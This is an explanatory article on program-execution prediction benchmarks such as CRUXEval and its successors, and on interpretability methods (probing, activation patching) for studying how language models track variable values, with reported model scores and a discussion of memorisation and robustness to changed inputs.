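# Program-execution prediction datasets for studying variable tracking in language models

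## What execution prediction asks of a language model

In execution prediction, a language model reads a short computer program and, without running it, states what the program would do. In most datasets, the model predicts the value that the program returns or prints on a given input, which researchers call output prediction. In others, it predicts the value of a particular variable partway through. Running the program would give the same answers instantly, so the task is useful mainly for studying how a model that learned to predict text arrives at them, and what it does with variables along the way.

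Take this program:

```
a = 3
b = a
a = 7
print(b)
```

The program prints 3 because the second line copies the current value of `a` into `b`, and the later change to `a` doesn't change `b`. Two different mistakes would lead a model to answer 7. It could repeat the most recent number in the text, or it could treat `b` as another name for `a` and look up `a` again at the end.

The program state is the set of values that all the variables hold at one moment. In the example, it is a = 3 after the first line, a = 3 and b = 3 after the second, and a = 7 and b = 3 after the third. A variable binding is the association of one name with its current value, so line three replaces the binding of a and leaves the binding of b unchanged. State tracking means keeping the values correct through a sequence of such operations. Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026), in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*,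 write it as s<sub>t</sub> = f(s<sub>t−1</sub>, x<sub>t</sub>), where the new state depends on the old state and the next piece of input. They distinguish it from looking up something that appeared earlier in the text, which transformers do very well. The example doesn't clearly require state tracking, because the answer 3 appears in the program and a model could copy it. If line two were `b = a * 2`, the answer 6 would not appear in the program, and the model would have to compute it.

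A model that reaches its answer through the intermediate values that execution would produce is simulating the program. A shortcut is a rule that often gives the right answer without those values. The rule "repeat the first number" gives the right answer for this program, although "repeat the last number" does not, so a correct answer tells a researcher almost nothing about how the model got it. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a small model on generated programs made of assignments, and for a long stretch of training it used a shortcut like this, mostly picking numbers from the first two lines.

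### Why researchers use code

Programs are unusually useful to interpretability researchers, who study how a model computes its output as well as what the output is, because an interpreter supplies both the correct answer and every intermediate state. Nobody can write down the exact sequence of states that a reader of ordinary prose should pass through. *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (Jin and Rinard, 2023) uses a standard formal definition in which the trace of a program on an input is the sequence of states that execution passes through, and the meaning of the program is the collection of all its traces.

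A researcher can also change one element of a program and recompute the answer. Four small edits to the example already separate simulation from both of the number-picking rules:

| Program | Correct output | Last number in the text | First number in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| `a = 3; b = a; a = 7; print(b)` | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| `a = 5; b = a; a = 7; print(b)` | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| `a = 3; b = a; a = 9; print(b)` | 3 | 9 | 3 |
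| `a = 3; a = 7; b = a; print(b)` | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| `a = 3; b = a; a = 7; print(a)` | 7 | 7 | 3 |

The first-number rule works for the first three rows but fails on the fourth, where the two middle lines are swapped. The first and second rows form a counterfactual pair, meaning two programs that differ in one controlled respect and have different known answers. In the third row the correct answer is still 3, so any change in a model's output there means that an irrelevant line has affected it.

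A dataset can also test intermediate values as well as the final answer. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) reports 93.0% accuracy on final outputs for its strongest model setting when the input led to a shorter run, but only about 65% on questions about the program state inside or just after a loop. The gap shows that a high score on short outputs can hide much weaker performance on intermediate state, but it does not prove that the model skipped the intermediate values, because the two kinds of question differ in several ways at once.

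### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all the models in this literature are transformers. A transformer first cuts the text into tokens, which in code are names, symbols, digits or short runs of characters. Each token position carries a vector, a long list of numbers, and a stack of layers revises the vectors one layer at a time. The running vector at a position is called the residual stream. Each layer adds to it twice. Attention heads bring in information from other positions, and then a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works on each position separately, transforms what has arrived. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write a layer as follows, leaving out a normalisation step:

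h′ = h + Attention(h)

h<sub>next</sub> = h′ + MLP(h′)

Because the layers add to the vector, information an early layer writes can stay available to later ones. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token.

Attention in these models runs only leftwards, so the 7 cannot influence the computation at the `a` in `b = a`. If attention heads fetch the value of `a` at that point and store it there, line three cannot change it. If the model doesn't retrieve the value until `print(b)`, both values of `a` are available, and it has to work out which one was current when the program assigned `b`. Both methods can produce the output 3, so telling them apart requires examining the model's vectors.

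### Reading a value with a probe

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property from a model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while producing an output. To look for the value of `b`, a researcher generates several thousand programs like the example, with other names and digits, and runs the model on each one. They save the residual stream at one layer and one position, say layer 10 at the final token, and label it with the true value of `b`, which the interpreter provides. The simplest probe multiplies the saved vector by a matrix of learned weights, adds a constant and picks the digit with the highest score. The researcher then tests the probe on new programs. If it is right 95% of the time at layer 10 but only about 10% of the time at layer 2, which is no better than guessing, the value has become readable somewhere between those layers.

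A high score shows only that the information is present in a form this probe can read. Barez and colleagues stress that later layers may never use it. A low score supports an even weaker conclusion, because the information may be present in a form too complicated for the probe.

Even the modest claim can be wrong. If every program in the set has the same four-line shape, "the value of `b`" and "the first number in the text" are the same label, so a probe's accuracy can't show which of them the activations encode. Mixing in programs like those in the fourth and fifth rows of the table removes that problem. A harder problem is that the activations could hold little more than a copy of the program text, and a powerful enough probe could learn to execute the code from that copy. The usual defences are to keep the probe simple and to train a second one on random labels. The second probe's accuracy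 shows how well a probe can fit labels that have nothing to do with the program. Subtracting it from the first probe's accuracy gives the selectivity, and a high selectivity is a sign that the activations encode the value.

Jin and Rinard used a better check, which depends on programs having exact meanings. They trained a transformer with 350 million parameters on 500,000 random programs that steer a robot around a grid. Each program followed five examples of the grid before and after it ran, and the model had to write a program that fitted the examples. The training text never included the states in between, but probes could read features of those states, such as the robot's position and direction, from the model's activations. A linear probe reached 63.2% accuracy and a probe with two hidden layers reached 82.3%, a gap that raises the suspicion that the larger probe was working out the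 states itself. To test this, they trained new probes to read the states that would result if the commands had other meanings. If the activations recorded only the program's text, the altered meanings should be about as easy to learn as the real ones. The new probes did worse, which is good evidence that the activations encoded the real semantics, though it leaves open whether the model used this information to choose the next command.

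### Testing a value with activation patching

Activation patching addresses use directly, by replacing an activation in one run with the activation from another run. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs. Applied to the first two rows of the table, they go like this:

1. Run the model on the clean program, which starts with `a = 3`, and save its activations. The answer is 3.
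2. Run it on the corrupted program, which starts with `a = 5`. The answer is 5.
3. Run the corrupted program again, but at one chosen layer and position overwrite the activation with the saved one. See whether the answer moves from 5 back towards 3.

The usual measure is the logit difference, here the score for 3 minus the score for 5. Researchers rescale it so that 0 means no change from the corrupted run and 1 means full recovery:

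effect = (LD<sub>patched</sub> − LD<sub>corrupted</sub>) / (LD<sub>clean</sub> − LD<sub>corrupted</sub>)

If the difference is +4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and +2 after the patch, the effect is 6/8, or 0.75. Repeating this for every layer and position shows where the value travels.

Patching the first digit at the bottom layer just restores the original program, and patching the final position at the top layer just restores the output, so the informative results lie between those corners of the map. The `a` in `b = a` is the same token in both programs, so its vector can differ between the runs only if attention has carried the 3 or the 5 there. If a patch at that position restores the answer 3, the model stored the value on line two and used it later. If patching has no effect at any position on line two, the value reached the end from line one by another route, and the model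 may be using the first-number shortcut.

A patch shows an effect on the output only under the chosen comparison. Both programs contain `a = 7` on line three, so this experiment cannot show what the model does with the 7. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains that a positive result concerns only what differs between the two inputs, and warns that the direction of patching matters. Copying clean activations into the corrupted run tests whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying corrupted activations into the clean run tests whether the originals were necessary to maintain it. Suppose two attention heads each carry the value of `b` to the final position, and either is enough. Corrupting either one alone changes nothing, so a researcher who ran only that test would wrongly dismiss both.

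The choice of corruption can also change the result. Some early work added random noise to the input, and Zhang and Nanda found that noise and token replacement can identify different components in the same model. They recommend replacement because noise may put the model into conditions that never arise with ordinary text. Replacement suits code, since exchanging one digit for another leaves an ordinary program. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) cautions that a patch can still carry several correlated variables across together, or combine activations that would never occur side by side. It recommends checking whether several interventions agree and repeating them on fresh examples.

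### One forward pass or a written answer

A language model generates each token with one forward pass through its stack of layers. If it must answer immediately, it has to compute the answer, 3, in a single pass. Writing "a is 3, b is 3, now a is 7" first gives it another pass for each token, and each pass can use the text already written. The model then only has to copy the last value it wrote for `b`.

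A transformer's number of layers can limit its ability to track state in long programs. Mozer and colleagues explain that, in general, each state update has to happen in a higher layer than the state it builds on, until the layers run out. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) states the limit formally. Assuming a widely held conjecture in complexity theory, a transformer of fixed depth cannot express the hardest kinds of state tracking at every length. One example is tracking the ball in a shell game as the cups are swapped. Some long sequences of updates avoid this limit because they reduce to a simpler calculation. The limit also gives no reason to expect failure on a four-line program, since it concerns how models handle increasing length.

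*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) shows the limit in small transformers that had to multiply long sequences of elements of a mathematical group, which amounts to tracking a running state. Models that wrote down each intermediate product solved every length tested, up to 128 elements. When the researchers erased the written products before the answer, accuracy fell to chance. Models trained without any writing handled short sequences, but their accuracy collapsed at a length that grew with the number of layers.

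Studies often call answering without written reasoning "single-pass", which is accurate only when the answer is one token long, such as the digit 3. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) acknowledges that an answer of m tokens takes m passes. When the answer is a list of nine numbers, the model can use the numbers it has already printed to work out the next one. Scores also differ considerably between direct answers and written reasoning. On *CRUXEval*, a benchmark of short Python functions, Gu, Rozière and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 scored 63% on output prediction when it answered directly and 81% when it reasoned in writing first. A map of activations from a single pass therefore explains little about a score that a model achieved by reasoning in writing.

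### Early work

Before transformers existed, Zaremba and Sutskever (2014), in *Learning to Execute*, trained an LSTM, a type of network that reads its input in sequence, to take in short Python programs one character at a time and output the integer they print. Its mistakes were often close to the right answer. For `print((5997-738))`, which prints 5259, networks from four training regimes gave 5101, 5101, 5249 and 5229. The scoring was lenient, since the network received the correct earlier digits before it predicted each new one. Zaremba and Sutskever wrote that imperfect prediction might rely heavily on memorisation, and that they did not know how far the learned procedure was from the correct one. Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021), in *Show Your Work*, trained a transformer of about 137 billion parameters to use a "scratchpad", where it wrote an execution trace, a record of each line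 executed and the variable values after it, before giving the answer. On small synthetic programs this raised accuracy from 20% to 41.5%. On Python problems written by people, the best tracing model solved 26.6% of tasks, against 10.3% for the best model that predicted the answer directly, but the tracing model had also trained on far more data. When both kinds of model had only the original 374 training tasks, direct prediction solved 10.3% and tracing 5.1%.

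## CRUXEval and the benchmarks that followed it

Early studies of execution prediction each used different programs, so their scores were hard to compare. In 2024, CRUXEval gave researchers a shared set of 800 short Python functions, each with one input and the output it produces. Gu and colleagues believed it was the first public benchmark of how well code models predict execution. Most later benchmarks extend it or try to fix one of its limits.

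### Construction

The strongest models of the time rarely failed completely on examples that people thought up, but they failed quite often on random but reasonable programs. Gu and colleagues therefore used Code Llama 34B, an open code model from Meta, to write the functions. Each prompt named one of 69 built-in Python methods (47 for strings, 11 for lists and 11 for dictionaries) and requested a function that used it, along with five test inputs. Each prompt also included two worked examples. When these were the same every time, the model soon repeated itself, and about 60,000 generations yielded only about 5,000 different functions. Rotating through 25 combinations of examples reduced the repetition, and the final set contained 102,000 functions with 489,306 input-output pairs. The outputs came from running the code.

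The inputs in the worked examples were deliberately random-looking, which made the benchmark much harder. Items from a trial with GPT-3.5 as the generator were easier, apparently because it tended to produce inputs like `"abcde"` rather than `"mai2!"`, which made the results easier to guess.

Filters then removed functions that did heavy arithmetic or ran for a long time. The remaining functions were 75 to 300 characters long and used no floating-point numbers. Integer operations needed at least one number that was 3 or smaller, and string and list operations needed at least one argument of length 3 or less. A function also had to finish within two seconds, give the same output every time, and run without errors, imports or side effects. The filters were meant to leave problems that a good programmer could solve in about a minute without writing anything down.

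Gu and colleagues drew repeated random samples from a pool of about 1,700 functions to decide how many to keep. They found that 800 were enough to rank Code Llama 34B reliably above Code Llama 13B. The 800 they kept are 3 to 13 lines long. A model's score still varies with the choice of functions, with a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, so a lead of about a point is weak evidence that one model is better than another.

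### Predicting an output and predicting an input

Each function supports two tasks. This item, with its variable names shortened, shows both:

```
def f(s):
    t = s.rstrip("a")
    t = t.rstrip("e")
    return t

assert f("xxxxaaee") == ??    # output prediction
assert f(??) == "xxxxaa"      # input prediction
```

The method `rstrip` removes a given character from the right end of a string and stops at the first character that differs. The input ends in `e`, so the first line removes nothing. The second line removes the two `e`s, and the function returns `"xxxxaa"`. GPT-4 answered `"xxxx"`, which is what the function would return if the two `rstrip` lines ran in the opposite order.

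For input prediction, the model sees the output and must supply an input that produces it. GPT-4 answered `"xxxxaae"`, which is correct, as is any string made of `xxxxaa`, then at least one `e`, then any number of `a`s. The output itself doesn't work as an input, because the first line would strip its last two letters. *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (2026) gives addition as another example, since two numbers have only one sum but many pairs of numbers can produce it. Comparing the model's answer with a stored input would mark many correct answers wrong, so CRUXEval scores both tasks by putting the answer into the `assert` line and running it.

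Output prediction is the more useful task for studying variables, since it has one right answer and one sequence of program states leading to it. A model could solve input prediction by working backwards, or by guessing an input and checking it. The two tasks also seem to be hard for different reasons. Models that did well on one generally did well on the other, but Gu and colleagues found little or no correlation between how hard a function was for output prediction and how hard it was for input prediction.

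Another of their examples comes closer to state tracking. The function appends copies of a list's own elements to its end, starting with the element fourth from the end, then the one third from the end, and so on down to the last. Since the list grows with each copy, positions counted from the end shift at every step. For `[2, 6, 1, 3, 1]` the correct output is `[2, 6, 1, 3, 1, 6, 3, 6, 6]`. GPT-4 gave `[2, 6, 1, 3, 1, 6, 1, 3, 1]`, the answer for a list whose positions stay fixed. GPT-4 may have run the loop and forgotten to update the list, or it may have taken the code for a familiar operation, "copy the last four elements to the end", and never run the loop at all. The output doesn't distinguish between these explanations, since both lead to the same wrong answer.

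### Scores in 2024 and now

The headline measure is pass@1, the probability that a single attempt is correct. Gu and colleagues sampled 100 answers per item from the open models and 10 from the GPT models, then averaged the share that passed:

pass@1 = (1/800) Σ<sub>i</sub> c<sub>i</sub>/n

Here n is the number of answers sampled for each item, and c<sub>i</sub> is the number of correct answers for item i. A model that gets an item right in seven of ten samples scores 0.7 on it.

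| pass@1 in 2024 (%) | Input, direct | Input, with written reasoning | Output, direct | Output, with written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code Llama 34B | 46.5 | 50.4 | 41.1 | 46.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 49.2 | 49.1 | 50.0 | 63.3 |
| GPT-4 | 67.1 | 74.8 | 63.4 | 81.9 |

Written reasoning helped most on output prediction, where a model can write down what each line does. It also introduced new mistakes. GPT-4 got one item right when it answered directly, but got it wrong when it reasoned in writing, because it wrongly stated that `77777` does not occur in `7747777722`. On 54 output items, GPT-4 was wrong in all ten attempts even with written reasoning. In one item, the function returned a certain phrase only for numbers below 1,000, but GPT-4 kept giving that phrase for 6173.

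Two other results from 2024 bear on what the benchmark measures. The first concerns WizardCoder 34B, a version of Code Llama 34B with further training on code-writing examples. This training raised the score on HumanEval, a test of writing functions from descriptions, from 53.7% to 73.2%, but left the score on CRUXEval output prediction almost unchanged, at 41.2% compared with 41.1%. Practice at writing code evidently did not improve the model's ability to follow it. In the second result, Code Llama 34B was trained on nearly 140,000 functions generated in the same way as the benchmark's. Even when half of the training mix consisted of the benchmark's own functions with different inputs, accuracy levelled off below 70%. Seeing a function in training was therefore not enough to supply the answer for a new input, which reduces the concern about memorisation, at least for this model.

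The 2024 scores are now far out of date. Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model from late 2025, scored 99.1% on output prediction and 98.8% on input prediction with written reasoning, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 98.0% and 98.4%. GPT-5.1 scored only about 71% on each in the same round of tests. This is far below what its other coding results would suggest, so the most likely cause is the prompt or the answer format.

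The test is even easier for a coding agent, which is a language model in a system that lets it run programs and use other software, because the agent can execute the function to find its output. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Codoku* that a few tool calls are enough to solve such a task, even if the agent understands nothing about the program. Execution prediction therefore remains informative only for models without tools. The best of these models score close to the maximum on CRUXEval when they reason in writing, but the benchmark can still separate smaller models, or models that must answer immediately.

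### Other languages, contest code and intermediate values

Several benchmarks widened the range of programs. CRUXEval-X (2024) extends the original functions to 19 programming languages. A language model translates each function and repairs errors that tests reveal. In principle, this lets a researcher compare the same computation across languages, though a translated function can be less natural than one written by a programmer. LiveCodeBench, a growing collection of programming-contest problems, includes an output-prediction task on functions that people wrote for those contests. These functions are more complex than CRUXEval's, and using recent problems lowers the chance that a model saw them in training. CodeSense (2025) takes code from real Python, C and Java projects and includes questions about individual statements as well as whole functions.

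REval is more relevant to variable tracking because it includes questions about the middle of a run. A model has to determine whether a given line executes, what value a variable holds after a line, which line comes next, and what the program outputs. *Enhancing the Code Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Consistency-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes REval's Incremental Consistency score, which penalises a model for getting a later question right after failing one that the answer should depend on. If a model gives the wrong value for a variable but the right final output, it probably did not reach the output through the value it reported. However, the model answers each question in a separate computation and may track a value correctly in one but not the other, which weakens this evidence.

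Li and colleagues changed the task so that a model with tools can't get the answer by running the program it is given. In a Codoku puzzle, that program is incomplete and can't run. The solver must fill in variables, constants and operators so that the program follows a prescribed path and returns a prescribed value. A generator builds the puzzles from scratch, so new ones are always available. Five recent models working as agents solved between 39% and 77% of the small puzzles, and the best solved 54% of the large ones. But the agents could run candidate solutions and write their own search programs, so their scores reflect both reasoning about values and skill at searching, which makes them hard to compare with scores for output prediction.

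### Longer runs and checkpoint states

*Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (October 2026) is the most thorough successor for studying variable tracking. It contains 400 cases from 371 Python and C++ programs. Of these, 318 come from hard LiveCodeBench problems and 22 from a second collection of contest programs. Another 30 are textbook algorithms, and the last 30 are different inputs to a single routine from NetworkX, a Python graph-analysis library.

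Each case has four questions. In two of them, the model sees the same program and has to give its final output, once for an input that leads to a shorter run and once for an input that leads to a longer one. The other two use the input with the longer run but stop the program at a checkpoint, one partway through a loop and the other just after the loop ends, and the model has to give the values of several variables. The researchers ran every program repeatedly to confirm that the checkpoints were reachable and the answers stable. At least one of the variables had to change between the two checkpoints.

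One contest program reads a string of 0s and 1s. At each character it updates two counters and adds one of them to a running total. The short input, `00110`, takes five passes through the loop and gives a total of 9. The long input, `01` repeated 501 times, takes 1,002 passes. At the checkpoint inside the loop, after 501 passes, the total is 63,250 and the two other variables in the question are both 500. After the loop, the total is 251,502 and the other two variables are both 2.

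A model could get these answers by carrying out all 1,002 updates correctly, but the repeated input also allows a much quicker method. The amounts added on odd-numbered passes are 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 1,000, and every even-numbered pass adds 2, so the total is 250,500 + 1,002 = 251,502. A model that detected this pattern after a few passes could skip nearly all the intermediate states, so a correct answer for a thousand-step run doesn't prove that the model simulated every step.

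The researchers tested four models without tools, three of them with reasoning both on and off, for seven settings in all. They got 11,151 gradable answers to 11,200 questions. Counting the missing ones as wrong changes no figure below by more than 0.8 points.

| Accuracy (%) | Output, shorter run | Output, longer run | State inside loop | State after loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high reasoning | 93.0 | 77.0 | 65.5 | 63.5 |
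| GPT-5.6 Sol, reasoning off | 46.2 | 32.9 | 7.8 | 12.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, high reasoning | 91.5 | 71.0 | 52.8 | 39.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, reasoning off | 19.2 | 14.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| GLM 5.3, high reasoning | 87.2 | 64.5 | 36.2 | 33.2 |
| Qwen3.8 27B, high reasoning | 82.0 | 44.2 | 16.5 | 14.5 |
| Qwen3.8 27B, reasoning off | 12.2 | 13.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Reasoning makes the largest difference. Across all four questions, it raised accuracy from 25.2% to 74.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, from 8.6% to 63.8% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and from 6.3% to 39.4% for Qwen3.8 27B, gains of 33.1 to 55.2 points. The comparison is imperfect because "off" for GPT-5.6 Sol means its developer's minimal reasoning setting, and nobody outside the companies knows how much computation each setting uses. The near-zero scores on state questions also need careful interpretation, because a model got no credit unless every requested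 variable was right.

Scores on short outputs also hide differences between models. GLM 5.3 and GPT-5.6 Sol are less than six points apart on shorter runs but about 30 points apart on the state questions.

The two output questions in each case show the same program, so the researchers could also compare each answer on the shorter run with its counterpart on the longer one. The Python cases gave 2,397 such pairs. In 528 pairs the model was right on the shorter run and wrong on the longer one, and in 147 it was wrong on the shorter run and right on the longer one. Accuracy fell by 15.9 points overall, with a 95% interval of 12.1 to 20.1. Most of the imbalance comes from the four high-reasoning settings, where 339 answers went from right to wrong and 26 from wrong to right. With reasoning off, the numbers were 189 and 121. Those settings got few of the shorter runs right, which left fewer answers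 that could go from right to wrong.

*Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* warns against attributing the drop to tracking state for longer. Besides running the loop more often, a new input can send the program down different branches, involve larger numbers and produce a longer answer. The researchers did not measure how many pairs kept the same branches, and they ran no control that changed only the number of passes. The 147 improvements illustrate this problem, since a longer run can end in an answer that is easier to get right.

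The output questions and state questions are also hard to compare. The state questions add code for a checkpoint, and the model must work out exactly when the checkpoint triggers and give several values in a structured format. In the contest program above, the total after the loop is also the program's final output, so the state question requires that number and two other values. A model could therefore compute the total correctly and still fail the state question.

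The researchers also looked for signs that models fail when they have too much state to keep track of. They measured the size of the program state at every step of a run and added these up:

L = Σ<sub>t</sub> |S<sub>t</sub>|

where |S<sub>t</sub>| is the size of the state at step t. If carrying many values through many steps were the main cause of errors, errors should become more common as L grows. A simple analysis that pooled the questions did show this for most of the Python results, but the pattern did not survive adjustment for the type of question, the model setting, the length of the run and the largest state reached. In 8,721 answers about 313 Python programs, doubling L then multiplied the odds of an error by 0.86, with an interval of 0.73 to 1.01. The result isn't strong evidence against the idea either. The researchers added the analysis after peer review, and L correlates so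 closely with the length of the run (0.93) that a regression can hardly separate the two.

A small pilot took a more direct approach by giving GPT-5.6 Sol a correct rule about how the loop behaves, such as a recurrence, for each of 12 hard programs. The model answered each case in three fresh sessions. It got 26 of 36 answers right with the rule and 24 without it. When it also had to show its reasoning, it got 24 right both with and without the rule. In some answers it stated the rule correctly but then made a mistake in the arithmetic, in tracking the state or in copying a value. The pilot had too few programs to settle much, but it suggests that misunderstanding what a loop does and miscalculating its result are separate sources of error.

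The choice of programs also limits the results. The models may have seen the contest problems or their solutions in training, and the researchers could not measure how often. The NetworkX routine was too hard. Models answered 6 of its 120 questions correctly in the best setting and none in the other six, so the results don't show why they failed.

### Why CRUXEval is awkward for looking inside a model

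To find out how a model reached an answer, researchers have to examine its activations, and CRUXEval is poorly suited to that.

Most CRUXEval answers take several tokens, whereas activation patching usually compares the scores of two possible next tokens. In the earlier list example, GPT-4's wrong answer matches the correct one for the first six elements and differs only at the seventh. Comparing scores for the first token would not help explain the mistake, and by the seventh element the model can work from the six it has already printed. *From Brewing to Resolution* (2026) traces how answers to code questions develop from layer to layer, but it leaves CRUXEval out of that analysis and uses it only to compare the models' overall ability.

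Strings cause another problem. Rahmani (2026), in *Debugging code world models*, examined the mistakes of Code World Model, a Meta model trained on execution traces. Strings make up 46% of CRUXEval's output answers but 73% of that model's wrong predictions. Rahmani attributes this higher share to tokenization. For example, the separator `-.` is a single token on its own, but in the string `a-.-.b` the same characters fall into different tokens, so a model asked to split the string at `-.` may fail to find the separator. Such an error is weak evidence about variable binding, because the model can track which variable holds the string and still misread its characters.

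CRUXEval also has no counterfactual pairs, because each function comes with only one input. Making such pairs afterwards is difficult, since an edit to the input may not change the answer. In the `rstrip` item, changing the last letter of `"xxxxaaee"` to `a` leaves the answer at `"xxxxaa"`, because the first line now removes the new letter and the second removes the remaining `e`. Changing the last two letters to `a` does change the answer, to `"xxxx"`. Either edit may also change how the input is tokenized, in which case positions in the two runs no longer line up for patching. Researchers who want two programs that differ only in the value of one variable are better off generating them as a pair.

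## What happens when inputs, code forms or language rules change

This loop adds up a list:

```
total = 0
for x in [2, 5, 4]:
    total += x
print(total)
```

Suppose a program sets `total` to 0, runs `total = total + x` for each `x` in `[2, 5, 4]`, and then prints `total`. The variable holds 2, 7 and then 11, so the program prints 11. If the update becomes `total = x - total`, the variable holds 2, 3 and then 1, and the program prints 1, although the code looks almost the same. Summing a list with a loop is a code idiom, a common way of writing a computation whose usual result a reader can recognise on sight. A model that recognises the idiom and adds up the list will answer 11 for both programs, while a model that simulates the loop will answer 11 for the first and 1 for the second.

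The example suggests a general test, which is to change whatever might be familiar about programs that a model gets right and see whether accuracy falls. Researchers have changed the inputs, the way the code is written, and even the meaning of the language's symbols. A fall in accuracy is hard to interpret because a less familiar program is often more difficult too. Subtracting the running total at each step is probably harder than adding to it, even for a model that simulates both loops. The model's wrong answer can help explain the error. Answering 11 to the second program suggests that the model relied on the idiom, whereas answering 3 suggests that it simulated the loop but missed the last pass.

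### New inputs for the CRUXEval functions

CRUXEval gives each function only one input, so a model that has memorised the output gets the same score as one that works it out. In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026) created new inputs by altering each original input according to its type. They removed duplicates and ran the function on each new input to get the correct output. For 684 of the 800 functions, they obtained ten new inputs on which the function ran without an error.

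Separate tests kept the original inputs and changed the code in ways that leave the output the same. One set of rewrites swapped the two sides of an operation, exchanged the branches of an `if`, turned `for` loops into `while` loops or inserted code with no effect. Another replaced the names in each function with names from 50 large Python projects. The new names were ordinary but unrelated to the function, which is a milder test than using names chosen to suggest a wrong answer.

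| Accuracy (%) | Original items | New inputs | Functions right on every input | Rewritten code | Renamed variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 99.1 | 79.6 | 56.1 | 76.4 | 75.8 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 96.8 | 96.6 | 82.8 | 87.9 | 93.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.1 | 99.4 | 97.2 | 95.8 | 98.4 |
| Nemotron 14B | 67.3 | 65.1 | 33.5 | 57.9 | 66.1 |
| DeepSeek R1 8B (distilled) | 64.9 | 62.9 | 29.7 | 61.7 | 61.3 |
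| Qwen2.5 Instruct 14B | 47.2 | 47.8 | 21.1 | 45.7 | 47.0 |

The last two columns aren't limited to the 684 functions, but each model's score on the original items differs by less than two points between the two sets.

GPT-5.2's accuracy fell by almost 20 points on the new inputs, to 79.6%. Its mistakes were concentrated in particular functions. If they were spread at random, it would get all ten inputs right for only about one function in ten, but it did so for 56% of the functions. On the rest, it got over 40% of the inputs wrong on average, so it can apparently simulate some functions reliably but not others.

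The new inputs don't seem to be harder in general. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Nano scored about the same on them as on the originals, and the eleven open models in the study lost only about one point on average. Something specific to GPT-5.2, or to how it ran, must account for most of its drop in score.

### Memorised answers in GPT-5.2

Memorisation is a likely explanation when a model scores highly only on published items. CRUXEval has been public since early 2024, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.2* page gives the model's knowledge cutoff as August 2025, so the model could have seen CRUXEval's items in training.

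The best evidence comes from another test, in which Spiess and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 the original functions and inputs but changed the instructions, asking it to keep track of types and report any exception. Its score fell from 99.1% to 76.2%, almost the same as its 76.0% on new inputs under those instructions. New inputs, rewritten code, new names and new instructions each lowered its score to between 75% and 80%, so it seems to have had an advantage only when the item and the prompt both appeared exactly as published. Recall of memorised text would produce this pattern, but so would an unnoticed difference in how the researchers ran the first test. Repeating that test would be the simplest check.

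In a training experiment with Code Llama 34B, Gu and colleagues showed that having seen a function doesn't reliably enable a model to predict its output for a new input. A model can therefore have memorized the published answers and still have to compute the outputs for other inputs.

Memorisation explains why GPT-5.2's score fell, but the model's settings probably explain why it was wrong on a fifth of such short functions. Spiess and colleagues used the default settings for all three commercial models, and OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-5.2*, lists the default reasoning effort as "none", so GPT-5.2 generated no reasoning before its answer. The standard CRUXEval prompt also asked for the answer without any extra text, so the model couldn't work through the program in writing. Its 75% to 80% is better read as a score for direct answers, and it is well above the 63% that GPT-4 achieved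 that way in 2024.

The same setting may explain why the smaller GPT-5 Nano did much better on new inputs than GPT-5.2, a result that surprised the researchers. They suggested that Nano might be a compressed version of a larger model and that compression can reduce overfitting. A simpler possibility is that Nano reasoned before it answered and GPT-5.2 didn't. Running GPT-5.2 with reasoning on would test this. Until then, its drop is good evidence that a published benchmark can overstate a model's ability, but poor evidence of how well GPT-5.2 can do at its best. Gemini 3 Pro handled the new inputs almost perfectly, with correct answers on every input for 97% of the functions.

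### Inputs that cause errors or longer runs

Some of the altered inputs made a function raise an exception, such as an `IndexError` when the code asks for item 4 of a three-item list. Spiess and colleagues collected 834 of these cases and asked the commercial models to predict what would happen. With the standard CRUXEval prompt, GPT-5.2 named the right exception 15% of the time, Gemini 3 Pro 49% and GPT-5 Nano 72%.

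These low scores mostly reflect the prompt, which requires a literal value and doesn't mention that a program might fail. When the researchers added an instruction about exceptions and one worked example, GPT-5.2's score rose to 81%, Gemini 3 Pro's to 98% and GPT-5 Nano's to 88%. In the first test, a model may have followed the program to the point of failure and then given a plausible value because the prompt required one, or it may not have noticed the failure without an instruction to look for it. The answers alone don't show which happened, but they do show that GPT-5.2 can predict exceptions. When the researchers ran normal inputs with longer instructions covering both types and exceptions, GPT-5.2 wrongly predicted an exception in about 4% of the cases that it had previously got right.

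A new input can also lengthen a run. Spiess and colleagues counted the decisions a program makes during execution, with each loop iteration and each condition counting as one. Averaged over all 14 models, accuracy was 59% on runs with at most one decision and 34% on runs with more than 27. Most models did worse as the number of decisions rose, as would be expected if they simulated the program step by step and sometimes made mistakes, but Gemini 3 Pro tended to do slightly better. The runs with more than 27 decisions came from only 75 functions, while those with at most one came from 462, so differences in difficulty between the functions also affect the comparison.

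### Rewritten and unrolled loops

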